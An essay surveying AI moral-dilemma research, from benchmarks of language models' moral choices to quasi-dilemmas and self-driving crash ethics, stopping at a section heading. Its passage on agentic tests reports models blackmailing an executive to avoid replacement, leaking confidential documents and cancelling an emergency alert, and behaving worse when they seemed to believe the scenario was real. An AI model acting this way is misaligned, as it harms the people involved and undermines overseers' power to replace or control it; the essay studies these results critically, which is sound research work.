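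In the ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, stories raised or lowered the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, and neutral stories shifted it about as much as unpleasant ones. Stories also changed the verdicts on a set of 250 longer conflicts from Reddit, but the direction of the change differed between models. The researchers tried pictures on three models and found similar but weaker effects.

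Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and neither did letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering. In one case its reasoning suggested that an earlier bad experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. The model seems to have been predicting what a person would do after such an experience, while the researchers wanted to know what someone should do. The question "which of the following would you do?" can arguably be read either way.

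Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as morally irrelevant is a matter of judgement and that their results may not carry over to larger models. Even so, a score on a forced-choice test may depend on the text that comes before the question, and in practice people usually ask for moral advice in the middle of a conversation about their troubles.

### Ranking a model's values

Researchers can combine many forced choices into a ranking of values. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, which introduced the dilemma set AIRiskDilemmas and a scoring method called LitmusValues. The dilemmas put an AI system in situations where it could, for instance, deceive people or seek power for the sake of something good. Each dilemma offers two actions, labelled with the values they serve, such as truthfulness, privacy or care. When a model chooses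 an action, the values it serves count as beating those served by the other action. LitmusValues uses many such results to give each value an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more points.

The researchers wanted an early warning of bad behaviour, so they tested whether the values a model ranked highly predicted how often it chose risky actions, both in the dilemmas and in HarmBench, a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The rankings predicted risky behaviour in both, and even a seemingly innocent value such as care could be associated with risk.

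The prediction within AIRiskDilemmas is partly circular, because the same choices produce both the ranking and the record of risky behaviour. The link with HarmBench is more interesting, since HarmBench's requests are not dilemmas. But each model has only one ranking and one HarmBench result, and models differ in many ways besides their values. Careful training, for example, might well change both the ranking and the HarmBench result. The link makes rankings worth investigating as a warning sign, but it doesn't establish that the values cause the behaviour.

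### Scoring the reasoning

A model can choose a defensible option for a bad reason, so MoReBench, a benchmark that Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, scores the model's reasoning instead of its verdict. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for the benchmark's 1,000 dilemmas, or about 23 for each. A criterion might be that the answer identifies everyone the decision affects. The model writes a free-form analysis of the dilemma, and a second model judges whether the analysis meets each criterion. The criteria have different weights and cover whether the analysis notices the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, helps with the decision and avoids harmful advice.

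Frontier models satisfied only about 60 to 75 percent of the criteria in MoReBench. Larger models did not reliably do better, unlike in Takemoto's Moral Machine study. Models also tended to favour particular ethical theories.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar dispute the pessimistic reading of these scores. They argue that the comparison is unfair because the philosophers had to list everything a good analysis might mention, while the models had to write a single coherent answer. When Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task for 100 of the dilemmas, the lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89 percent of the experts' criteria. The same models' free answers had satisfied 68 to 72 percent.

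The models' lists also contained many points that the experts had missed. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the experts, 11 models produced 5,748 criteria with no counterpart in the experts' lists, while 2,542 of the experts' criteria had no counterpart in the models' lists. Zhu and Lazar also judged 44 percent of the experts' criteria to be less general than MoReBench's instructions required, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

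This is a good argument that MoReBench's scores understate what models know. The evidence that models reason well is weaker, because the listing task hardly separates good models from bad ones. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7 percent of the experts' criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its free answers scored only 54.1 percent. Either Mistral 7B understands moral problems about as well as a frontier model, or almost any model can produce a list long enough to catch most of the points. Zhu and Lazar themselves say moral reasoning is not about naming as many considerations as possible. GPT-5.4 also helped decide which criteria were unique to each side, and its own lists scored best on that measure.

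Huang and colleagues studied how moral reasoning develops by having GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B reason in four steps about everyday moral questions. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories. The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58 percent of the time. It often had only about 35 points, so a small change of emphasis could displace it, and the changes don't necessarily indicate confusion. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, holding a model to one theory removed the benefit of reasoning in steps. Average accuracy was 60.8 percent when the models could mix theories and 53.4 percent when they could not.

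### Following instructions about priorities

Most of these tests measure what a model chooses without guidance. A hospital that deploys a model may care more about whether it can follow the hospital's priorities, even where they differ from the model's own tendencies. In August 2026, *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues) tested this with 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, robots and conflicts between people. Each of ten models chose first without guidance and then with an ordered list of moral rules. In the footbridge case, for example, the first rule might forbid direct physical harm to humans, and the second might be to minimise the number of humans harmed. The score gives each rule more weight than all the lower rules combined.

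Without guidance, nine of the ten models put avoiding direct harm ahead of reducing total harm. All ten changed their behaviour to some extent when given a list of priorities, but several didn't follow it reliably, for instance when it ranked humans above animals and animals above robots. Gemma 4 26B had the best average score with instructions, 0.924 out of 1, and Command-R 7B had the worst, 0.841.

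Measuring the default and instructed choices separately is an improvement, because a model that happens to agree with one rule may not be able to follow a different one. The finding about defaults is harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues counted a refusal as inaction, reasoning that doing nothing has foreseeable consequences, so a model that declines to answer the footbridge case is recorded as choosing not to push. They also report that models scored better on lists headed by a ban on direct harm than on lists about reducing total harm, and infer that bans are easier for models than comparisons. But they warn elsewhere that scores on different lists are not comparable, since the lists contain different numbers and kinds of rules.

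*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) lets models explain in their own words what they would do and why, instead of choosing from fixed options. Its 10,000 dilemmas, written in Chinese, come from everyday life and involve several values at once. In one, a pesticide dealer faces a government ban, a father who opposes any change, farmers who distrust the alternatives and competitors who threaten a boycott. Two other models then match the reply to one or more of four prepared options, each with a list of about 13 points, and check how many of those points the reply mentions. GPT-5.1 scored highest of the eight models tested.

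A reply can match several options, so the model isn't limited to one action. But the test can still detect only what the prepared options cover, and a longer reply is more likely to mention the expected points.

### From answers to actions

Even a well-reasoned answer to a written dilemma may not reliably predict what a model does when it has to act repeatedly. In *TPvG*, Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) adapted a psychology experiment in which people could keep money or spend it to reduce electric shocks to another person. They gave 11 models this choice in text, either once or as a series of decisions.

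The models kept an average of £0.36 when asked once what they would choose to do, and £7.28 when they decided trial by trial how much to spend. GPT-4o went from keeping nothing to £8.14, and DeepSeek-V3 from nothing to £7.65. Only Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen-Max kept nothing in either format. The average fell to £4.86 when the models also read descriptions of how the other person's hand moved after each shock.

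The single question asked what the model would do, while the repeated ones asked how much it would spend, so repetition may not be the only cause. Also, no one actually received a shock. But a generous answer to a single question didn't predict what most of these models would do over a series of choices.

The best-known tests of models acting as agents are the scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies a goal and control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model reads that the firm's new direction conflicts with the model's goal and that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon. Other emails reveal that the executive is having an affair. The model can write any response, but the researchers built the scenario so that blackmail is the obvious way to avoid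 being replaced.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In another scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a competitor. In a third, deliberately more extreme, many were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die. Instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. (The training on ethical advice that Kutasov and colleagues tested in 2026 was an attempt to prevent the same kind of misbehaviour.)

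These scenarios are temptations more than dilemmas, because a model can fail at its goal without violating any moral norm. The firm itself has decided to change direction and replace the model, so it wants the model to accept the decision. The case would be different if the goal were itself a duty, such as keeping a patient alive. As they stand, the scenarios have a right answer, so a failure is easier to recognise than in the switch case.

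Results are also hard to interpret because a model may not believe the scenario is real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This could mean that models behave worse when they think the stakes are real, but a model's statements about its situation are not a reliable record of what caused its choice.

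Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately limited the models' options and forced them to choose between failure and harm. They note that real deployments usually offer subtler alternatives, such as raising the problem with a user, and that placing so many important facts close together may have made blackmail unusually conspicuous. At the time, they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96 percent blackmail rate therefore applies to a model with few options, and it could be much lower if the same model had an obvious person to appeal to.

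## What happens when another option can be found

Many situations that look like moral dilemmas have a way out that the agent has not thought of yet. Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues (2018), in *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that designers should build machines to look for one before they settle for the lesser evil. They call a situation a moral quasi-dilemma if:

1. the agent knows of several courses of action, one of which may be doing nothing, and knows that each violates some norm;
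2. the agent doesn't immediately know of a course of action that satisfies every norm.

Whether a situation is a quasi-dilemma therefore depends on what the agent knows. A runaway train may be a quasi-dilemma for a driver who has never noticed the emergency brake, but a driver who knows about the brake may face no dilemma.

The idea predates the name. Kasenberg and colleagues quote a 1983 article in which Philippa Foot wrote that an agent should "rack his brains for a way out" before declaring that a conflict is real. In that article, Foot denied that irreconcilable obligations count against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts.

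Their more direct source was a blog post, *Virtue Ethics for Robots*, in which Hicks (2014) imagines an automated weapons system facing an enemy squad that has barricaded itself in a building with a dozen children. Attacking would endanger the children, and holding back may let the squad escape. But the system could also use smoke to drive everyone out, call for support, or rush in and rely on its reaction times. Hicks calls the ability to find such options in the details of a situation "tactical creativity", and complains that robot ethics generally assumes the options are known in advance.

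Hicks admitted to knowing the field only slightly, but the complaint applies to most of it. HERA, GenEth and the models trained on the Moral Machine all evaluate options that somebody has supplied. The unmanned aircraft that Dennis and colleagues designed, which could request new plans, is a partial exception.

Hicks's other example is a car that must hit either a child who runs into the road or the parked cars alongside. Hicks suggests no creative way out of this one, and a car would have almost no time to find one. Kasenberg and colleagues list four factors that separate such cases from more hopeful ones:

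- Solvability. A way out may or may not exist, and the agent can settle the question only by finding one or by ruling out every possible plan, which is rarely feasible.
- The source of the uncertainty. There may be too many plans to check, or the agent may lack a fact about the world, such as where the emergency brake is.
- The kind of exploration. Thinking through plans has little effect on the world, but pressing an unknown button may make things worse.
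- Time pressure. The agent may have to act before it has finished searching.

All four matter in their example of a military drone that finds a terrorist who is about to kill twelve people. The drone can strike first, but its weapon would also hit four civilians. This is a dilemma for a system that decides only whether to fire, which is how they describe Arkin's governor. But the drone might find a better angle of attack among a vast number of flight paths, or lure the terrorist away from the civilians. Whether luring would work depends on the terrorist's state of mind, so the drone might have to try it to find out. It has only until the attack begins to do any of this.

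### Ten seconds in the cab

In their main example, you are in the cab of a train heading for five workers, and the brakes have failed. A switch will divert the train towards one worker on another track, and you will reach the junction in about ten seconds. The cab may also contain buttons and levers whose effects you don't know. You have to decide how long to look for a better option.

Kasenberg and colleagues don't put numbers on this, but an invented example can illustrate it. Suppose you have ten seconds and need the last one to throw the switch. If each of the nine seconds spent searching has a 5 percent chance of turning up a harmless way out, the chance of finding nothing is 0.95⁹, or about 63 percent. In that case you throw the switch and one person dies, so the expected number of deaths is about 0.63, compared with 1 if you throw the switch immediately.

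However, the search has to stop in time. If you search through the tenth second as well, your chance of success rises to 40 percent, but you miss the junction, and five people die if the search fails. The expected number of deaths is then 0.95¹⁰ × 5, or about 3.

The result also changes if exploring could cost you the switch. Suppose you search by pressing buttons, and one of them might disable it, after which nothing can save the five. Let *p* be the chance per second of finding a way out, *q* the chance of losing the switch, and *c* = 1 − *p* − *q* the chance that neither happens. After nine seconds,

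expected deaths = 5 × *q* / (*p* + *q*) × (1 − *c*⁹) + *c*⁹

With *p* still at 5 percent, this gives:

| Chance per second of losing the switch | Expected deaths after searching | Expected deaths without searching |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 1 |
| 1.25% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2% | 1.21 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.92 | 1 |

The break-even point depends on how each outcome compares with throwing the switch at once. Finding a way out saves one more life, and losing the switch leads to four more deaths, so pressing buttons is worthwhile only if success is more than four times as likely as losing the switch.

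These figures assume that the ninth second of searching is as likely to succeed as the first. If there may be no way out, each failure makes it less likely that one exists. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a way out exists and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of finding it in any given second. The first second has a 5 percent chance of success, but after four failures the chance for the next second falls just below 4 percent. If pressing buttons carries a 1 percent risk per second, you should press them for four seconds and then throw the switch, but if you are only thinking, you should continue until the ninth.

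These calculations include only deaths, and people who reject that way of deciding may reach different conclusions about risky exploration. Someone who thinks it wrong to divert the train would not use the switch, and so loses nothing by risking its loss. But when searching risks nothing, almost any moral view supports it. Searching lowers the expected number of deaths, as a utilitarian wants, and gives someone who refuses to kill the one worker a chance to save the five anyway. Designers can then agree that a machine should search without first agreeing on what it should do if the search fails.

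### Alternatives closed off on purpose

A natural reply is that the switch case has two options because its author says so, and anyone who looks for an emergency brake is answering a different question. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this. They write that critics who call trolley problems unrealistic often misread the purpose of these problems, which is to bring out features of moral judgement with a deliberately contrived scenario. Foot could not have used the case to examine double effect if readers had been free to save everyone.

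The reply defends the thought experiment well, but it is a poor reason to build a robot that considers only two actions. A reader of the thought experiment is told that there is no third option, whereas a robot in a real cab has no such guarantee. If it wrongly treats its list of actions as complete, it will violate a norm that it could have respected. If it searches for another option when none exists, it wastes some time, which may be harmless or disastrous depending on the deadline.

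Kasenberg and colleagues take more seriously the worry that finding the morally relevant options may be too much to ask of a machine. A robot can do countless things in a second, and picking out the ones that matter morally is an instance of the frame problem, the notoriously difficult problem of working out what matters to a decision without examining everything. They answer that nobody should expect a machine to solve every solvable case in time, only to try as well as current methods allow. This standard is fair but hard to check, because a machine that searches well and finds nothing throws the switch, just like a machine that never searched.

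### What people choose when they have more options

Researchers have added options to dilemmas in several experiments, and people's answers have often changed. When crash surveys offered the option of treating everyone equally, for example, most people chose it over sparing women or men.

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested whether people would choose a middle course in a dilemma about war. Country A is certain to win and can shorten the war by bombing civilians. If it drops no bombs, 6 million conscripted soldiers will die. If it kills 4 million civilians, the other side will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. Between these extremes, every four civilians killed saves about six soldiers.

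The 1,745 participants said what felt morally right in 21 versions of the dilemma with different numbers. They answered each version twice, once when neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war and once when one group had supported it or volunteered. Of the participants, 71 percent made a compromise judgement in at least one of the two conditions, sacrificing some civilians but not as many as possible. When a compromise was available, these people chose it 58 percent of the time.

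Compromises might just reflect confusion, so Guzmán and colleagues checked whether the answers were consistent. Someone who judges one outcome more right than another in one version of the dilemma shouldn't reverse that ranking when only the numbers change. Simulated participants who answered at random contradicted themselves a median of 61 times. Around 60 percent of the people who compromised never contradicted themselves, which is strong evidence that they were weighing the two groups' lives in a stable way.

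The researchers see this as a problem for the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory, in which an emotional alarm forbids harming people while slower reasoning favours saving the greater number. In their view, that alarm doesn't allow for compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) report Greene's answer that the theory doesn't rule out compromise. They reply that it still can't explain why the compromises are so consistent.

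Whichever theory is right, a version with only two options would have recorded many of these people as favouring an extreme they did not think best. But a compromise does not resolve the dilemma. Killing 2 million civilians to save 3 million soldiers still violates the norm against killing civilians, and it results in 5 million deaths in total, a million more than full bombing would cause. Kasenberg and colleagues allow a search to end with an option that violates some norm less seriously than the obvious options do. Whether this compromise qualifies depends on how one weighs the lives, which is the question the dilemma raised.

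An extra option can also affect people's judgement after it is no longer available. In 2008 Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a bystander who can turn the trolley onto the one worker or onto themselves. She argued that a bystander who would not sacrifice themselves has no right to sacrifice the worker, even in the ordinary switch case. In *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem* (2013), Di Nucci tested whether thinking about Thomson's version changes people's answers to the ordinary one, using 152 online participants in three groups.

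| What the group answered first | People | Would divert the trolley in the ordinary switch case |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary switch case | 45 | 66.7% |
| A version with the option of self-sacrifice | 75 | 38.7% |
| A version with a second side track and another person on it | 32 | 56.3% |

Di Nucci thinks this supports Thomson. The difference between the first two groups is statistically reliable, but the difference between the last two is not, as Di Nucci acknowledges in a footnote. The study therefore doesn't establish that self-sacrifice in particular made people less willing to divert the trolley. The group that saw the self-sacrifice version first may also have been unusually reluctant to intervene. Half of them chose to do nothing in that version, compared with 18 percent in an earlier study by Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser that used the same wording.

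Extra options can also make people more willing to favour killing. In *When killing the heavy man seems right*, Wiegmann and Meyer (2015) tested Peter Unger's prediction that adding options to the footbridge case would make people favour pushing the man, and described the effect as "making people utilitarian by simply adding options". Adding options therefore does not necessarily make a dilemma more neutral, either for people or for Ecoffet and Lehman's simulated agents.

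### Four options for language models

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) extended this kind of experiment to language models. Its MoralAltDataset contains 307 dilemmas, each with two original options. In 156 of them, which GPT-5 developed from film plots, a person faces the conflict. In the other 151, adapted from AIRiskDilemmas, an AI system does.

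Each dilemma also has two added options of about 25 words or fewer. The compromise uses a definite rule, such as a threshold or a deadline, to keep an important aim from each side. The other, a reframed option, changes the conflict, for instance by involving somebody the dilemma left out or by treating a personal quarrel as an institutional problem. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers filtered the results.

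Five people judged each dilemma with two options, and five judged it with four. The two conditions used separate groups, so we can compare overall patterns but can't tell whether anyone would have changed their mind. Fifteen models answered both versions. Choi and colleagues put each question to them in five wordings, shuffled the options and took the majority answer. The table shows how often people and models chose the added options when they had all four.

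| Who chose | Human-written: compromise | Human-written: reframed | Human-written: either | GPT-5-written: compromise | GPT-5-written: reframed | GPT-5-written: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 37.8% | 24.5% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 69.9% | 20.3% | 90.2% |
| Other closed models | 29.3% | 16.1% | 45.4% | 55.0% | 31.1% | 86.1% |
| Open models | 20.4% | 14.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 75.1% |
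| Average of all 15 models | 25.9% | 15.0% | 41.0% | 52.1% | 29.9% | 82.0% |

People chose an added option in about 61 percent of dilemmas overall and models in about 60 percent, but the models' rate depended on who had written the option. Models chose options written by people half as often as those written by GPT-5, while people chose both about equally often. The gap appeared in all 15 models, from 14 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 52 for Qwen 3.5 122B, so it cannot be explained only by GPT-5 recognising its own work.

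One explanation is that language models tend to choose options written in a language model's style. The study can't confirm this, because no dilemma appeared with both human-written and GPT-5-written options. The two sets of dilemmas may differ in other ways, for example because the human writers could skip dilemmas they found intractable. People's steady rates are some evidence against a large difference between the sets, but models' choices may depend on differences that don't affect people's. Choi and colleagues already have the material for a better test, since 13 models and the human writers wrote added options for the same 164 dilemmas.

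Someone who picked at random among the four options would choose an added one half the time. People did so somewhat more often, mainly because they liked compromises. The models' results depended on their instructions, which told them to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. When Choi and colleagues gave 12 of the models a neutral prompt instead, all 12 chose the added options less often, and their average fell from 58 to 49 percent, about what random choice would produce.

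The models also didn't agree closely with people about which dilemmas called for an added option. They chose one in about 67 percent of the dilemmas where most people had done so, and in 50 percent of the others. Both people and models rarely chose the added options in the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, although there were few such dilemmas.

Adding options also changed which values the choices served, as labelled by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the film-based dilemmas, both people and models moved towards options labelled as serving wisdom. Seven models examined in detail moved away from freedom by 4 to 8 percentage points, while people hardly did. A ranking of a model's values from two-option dilemmas may therefore not hold when the model has more options.

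### Who writes better alternatives

Choosing a listed alternative is easier than thinking of one, so Choi and colleagues also compared the quality of alternatives that people and models wrote. They recruited 61 raters online, all with university degrees, to compare pairs of alternatives drawn from 100 dilemmas. The table shows how often raters preferred the alternatives from each source.

| Author | Compromise: overall | Compromise: feasibility | Reframed: overall | Reframed: feasibility |
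|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 59.5% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

The models clearly did better than people overall, but GPT-5's reframed options seemed barely more feasible than people's, and Qwen's seemed less feasible than people's. Separate evaluators who scored the texts against checklists found a similar pattern. People scored 57.8 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 88.5 on whether a compromise settled the conflict without causing new ethical problems. Their scores were much closer, at 80.0 and 85.3, on whether the compromise was realistic in the scenario. Philosophy specialists who judged reframed options by deontological, utilitarian and virtue-ethical criteria also preferred the models' options, giving people an average of 74.5 and GPT-5 an average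 of 89.2.

This is good evidence that a model can write a better short proposal than a graduate student working quickly. The human writers had about two hours for at least 15 dilemmas, or roughly eight minutes for each pair of alternatives, and had to write in English. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, and a plan that depends on a hospital board agreeing to an emergency meeting may read well but fail because the board can't be reached.

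The writing task also differs from a quasi-dilemma because each prompt required the model to produce an alternative. The model didn't have to decide whether one existed or whether looking for it was worth the time. A model that always proposes an alternative will sometimes do so when none exists.

### What a searching agent would need

The train example suggests that an agent in such cases would need to notice that every option it knows of violates a norm, remember the least bad one, and reserve enough time to carry it out. Meanwhile, it would need to generate new plans and check them against its norms, starting with the most promising. Before trying anything physical, it would also need to estimate the possible downsides. Kasenberg and colleagues think that some attempts, such as shouting and waving at the workers on the track, may even be obligatory because they are so unlikely to do harm.

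For generating plans, they suggest borrowing from research on creative problem-solving. In *The MacGyver Test*, Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) define a "MacGyver problem", named after a television character who escapes danger using household objects such as paper clips. They use "world" to mean everything an agent could perceive and do, including what it does not yet know about. In a MacGyver problem, the agent can reach its goal in its world, but not with what it currently knows.

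In one example, a robot has to move a block without touching it. It knows only how to grasp and carry things, so the task is impossible until it discovers that it can cover the block with a towel and push both. In another, the screwdriver is missing and the robot has to discover that a coin will turn the screw. The agent solves such problems by exploring, observing or taking advice until it has learned enough for ordinary planning to work.

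Sarathy and Scheutz proved that an agent can in principle determine whether it faces a MacGyver problem, because the possible states are finite and it could search them all. They also proved that making this determination is intractable in general, since the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A practical agent therefore has to start searching for a solution without knowing whether one exists.

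Kasenberg and colleagues suggest treating quasi-dilemmas as a kind of MacGyver problem in which the goal is to satisfy every norm. The fit is only partial, because a MacGyver problem has a solution by definition and a quasi-dilemma may have none. Also, an agent that already knows all the relevant actions but has too many combinations to check is in a quasi-dilemma but not a MacGyver problem. The MacGyver definition fits best when the agent is missing a fact or an action, like the driver who doesn't know about the brake.

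Success is also harder to recognise in moral cases. An agent can check whether a screw is tight, but a plan that violates none of its listed norms may still do harm that nobody thought to list. The more unusual the plans an agent considers, the more likely it is to find such a plan. It therefore needs a better set of norms to search for new options than to choose between two familiar ones.

Since 2018, researchers have built several of the parts. *Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction* (2020) covers tool construction and describes other work that lets a robot discover previously unknown actions that it can perform. *Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) covers the MacGyver problem for newer kinds of model, but neither paper is about moral conflicts.

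*Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas* (Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that discusses dilemmas with people. In one of these, the Heinz dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. The paper's example of a creative answer is to call for health insurance for everyone. This might prevent the next such case, but it would not help Heinz's wife, so it is not a way out in the sense that Kasenberg and colleagues had in mind.

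*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that should avoid pushing people into the water and should also rescue people who are drowning. It treats the clash between these duties as an apparent conflict and leaves open whether the result is a genuine dilemma. None of these projects set out to build the whole agent that Kasenberg and colleagues proposed, which would search for new options, check them against norms and act by a deadline. The language models in Choi and colleagues' study can propose new options, which seemed the hardest part in 2018, but in the study they had no deadline and did not risk losing the chance to pull a switch while they searched.

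## What deployed vehicles and chatbots face

Driverless cars and chatbots are now used widely enough to show how often real systems face conflicts like the ones in these tests. People were asking about such conflicts in cars before this evidence existed. In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, a member of an influential working group recalls that journalists, regulators and academics asked about "who to kill" more often than anything else. The group briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated driving.

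### The dispute over crash dilemmas

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Nyholm and Smids argued that self-driving car accidents differ from the trolley problem in three ways. Many people decide a car's response in advance, whereas a bystander at a switch decides alone and on the spot. The trolley problem also leaves out moral and legal responsibility, and it treats outcomes as certain when a real car could only estimate them.

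Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies to four objections, including the claim that cars will never face a trolley-style choice. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough to choose whom to hit could probably avoid the crash, while a car moving too fast to avoid it would probably lack the control to choose. A possible counterexample is a bus that swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, forcing the car to hit either the bus or the side of the bridge.

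Keeling's main reply is that trolley cases would be useful even if they never happened. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law roughly predicts how real gases behave. Similarly, an idealised case can show which features of an action matter morally, and real actions may share those features.

In Keeling's example, a self-driving car encounters a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill one person and save the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, so a theory on which only the amount of harm matters must be wrong. It seems to matter whether the car does the harm or allows it.

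Keeling's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that trolley cases are irrelevant, but the comparison with physics is too generous to these cases. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law, while nobody has a similar way to measure how far a moral judgement about an idealised crash applies to a real one. Keeling also uses the example against researchers who had called avoiding harm the "main safety goal" of a driver, but calling it the main goal doesn't commit them to the view that nothing else matters.

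Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking is always the least risky response for a car in a trolley-style situation, given the car's limited information and the physics of braking and tyre grip. A tyre has only so much grip, so a car that uses some of it to swerve has less left for slowing down. If Davnall is right, braking solves many supposed dilemmas between swerving and staying on course. The argument doesn't settle Keeling's motorcycle case, where the question is whether the car should do something riskier to protect others.

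### Risk, neural networks and politics

Another objection is that trolley cases leave out too much. Keeling accepts that they omit who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes its passengers, but replies that this only makes them incomplete. If the difference between a car killing someone and letting them die matters, it still matters when other factors are also relevant.

The more serious omission is risk. Nyholm and Smids hold that reasoning about risks is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk:

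expected value of an action = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × value of the outcome)

In an invented example, a pedestrian at the kerb will step out with probability *p*. If the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian steps out, the car hits them, an outcome valued at −100. If the car brakes hard, a passenger has a 10 percent chance of a minor injury, valued at −5. Keeping speed has an expected value of −100*p* and braking has one of −0.5, so the car should brake if *p* is above 0.5 percent. The car's sensors help to estimate *p*, but they cannot supply the −100 or the −5. Keeling claims that trolley cases help with these values, which a designer needs whether or not there is any risk.

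The reply works for moral views that can put a number on every outcome. Keeling allows the number to reflect whether the car killed the pedestrian or merely let them die, so the formula isn't limited to counting casualties. The reply works less well for strict prohibitions. Someone who thinks a car must never kill one person as a means of saving others still has to decide whether it may take a 1 percent chance of doing so. Forbidding any risk would stop the car from driving, and assigning the killing a number would turn the prohibition into a trade-off. The footbridge case doesn't help answer this question because its outcomes are certain.

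Critics also object that cars can't deliberate in the way trolley cases assume. A principle drawn from these cases suggests explicit rules, but engineers rely heavily on neural networks. Keeling concedes that this objection works against philosophers who write crash algorithms. One such algorithm compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. It requires the number of people involved and each person's chance of survival, and a car can't be expected to have that information.

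Keeling would use trolley cases to explain what makes an action right, rather than to specify how the car should reason. Engineers, philosophers and others affected could then apply that explanation when they design the car. This avoids the objection but leaves most of the design problem unsolved. A team might agree that using someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, and still not know how to train a network to act on the difference.

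The last objection is that the problem is political. Himmelreich argues that because people disagree about trolley cases, society needs a compromise they can accept, not a moral theory. Keeling agrees that a policy for cars needs broad acceptance, but denies that acceptance is enough, since the public might accept an immoral policy. Laws against theft and murder also rest partly on moral arguments and still have public support. Both can be right, because a moral argument can give a legislature a reason to rule out a policy, but it gives a carmaker no authority to impose one.

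Keeling defends a fairly modest use of trolley cases. They can help show which considerations matter, but they aren't a realistic sample of the situations cars face, and Keeling rejects using them as inputs to a crash program.

### Conflicts in ordinary driving

Several of the critics would rather study the small risks that a car takes on every trip. Goodall (2017), in *Risk Management*, treats the ethics of driving as part of the engineer's usual job of managing risk. For example, a patent awarded to Google in 2015 describes a driverless car waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the next lane would give the car a better view, but there is a small chance that its sensors have missed another car in its blind spot. The car weighs the value of the information against the risk of getting it.

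A company that programs such a choice makes it for every car it runs, so a slightly too bold setting affects many more people than one slightly too bold driver does. If a bolder setting saved ten seconds per ride, it would save about 72,000 hours a year at half a million rides a week. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued travel time at $13.30 an hour and the prevention of a death at $9.4 million. By those figures, the time saved justifies the setting only if it causes fewer than about one extra death in 250 million rides. Whoever chooses the setting is trading time against lives, even though no passenger would notice a dilemma on any of these rides.

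Ordinary driving also raises questions of fairness. Researchers have found that human drivers are less likely to stop for black pedestrians at crossings, so a car that learns from human drivers may do the same. American courts base damages partly on the victim's lost income, which gives a manufacturer a financial reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas.

Sometimes two traffic rules conflict. If an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting at a red light, the car may have to edge over the stop line to let it through. This is not a moral dilemma in the sense used in machine ethics, because crossing the line slowly, with nobody in the way, matters far less than letting the ambulance pass. The hard part is noticing the ambulance, working out that there is room to move, and not hitting a cyclist on the way. A program that could only weigh two given options would be of little use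 until another system had handled those tasks.

### 271 million miles

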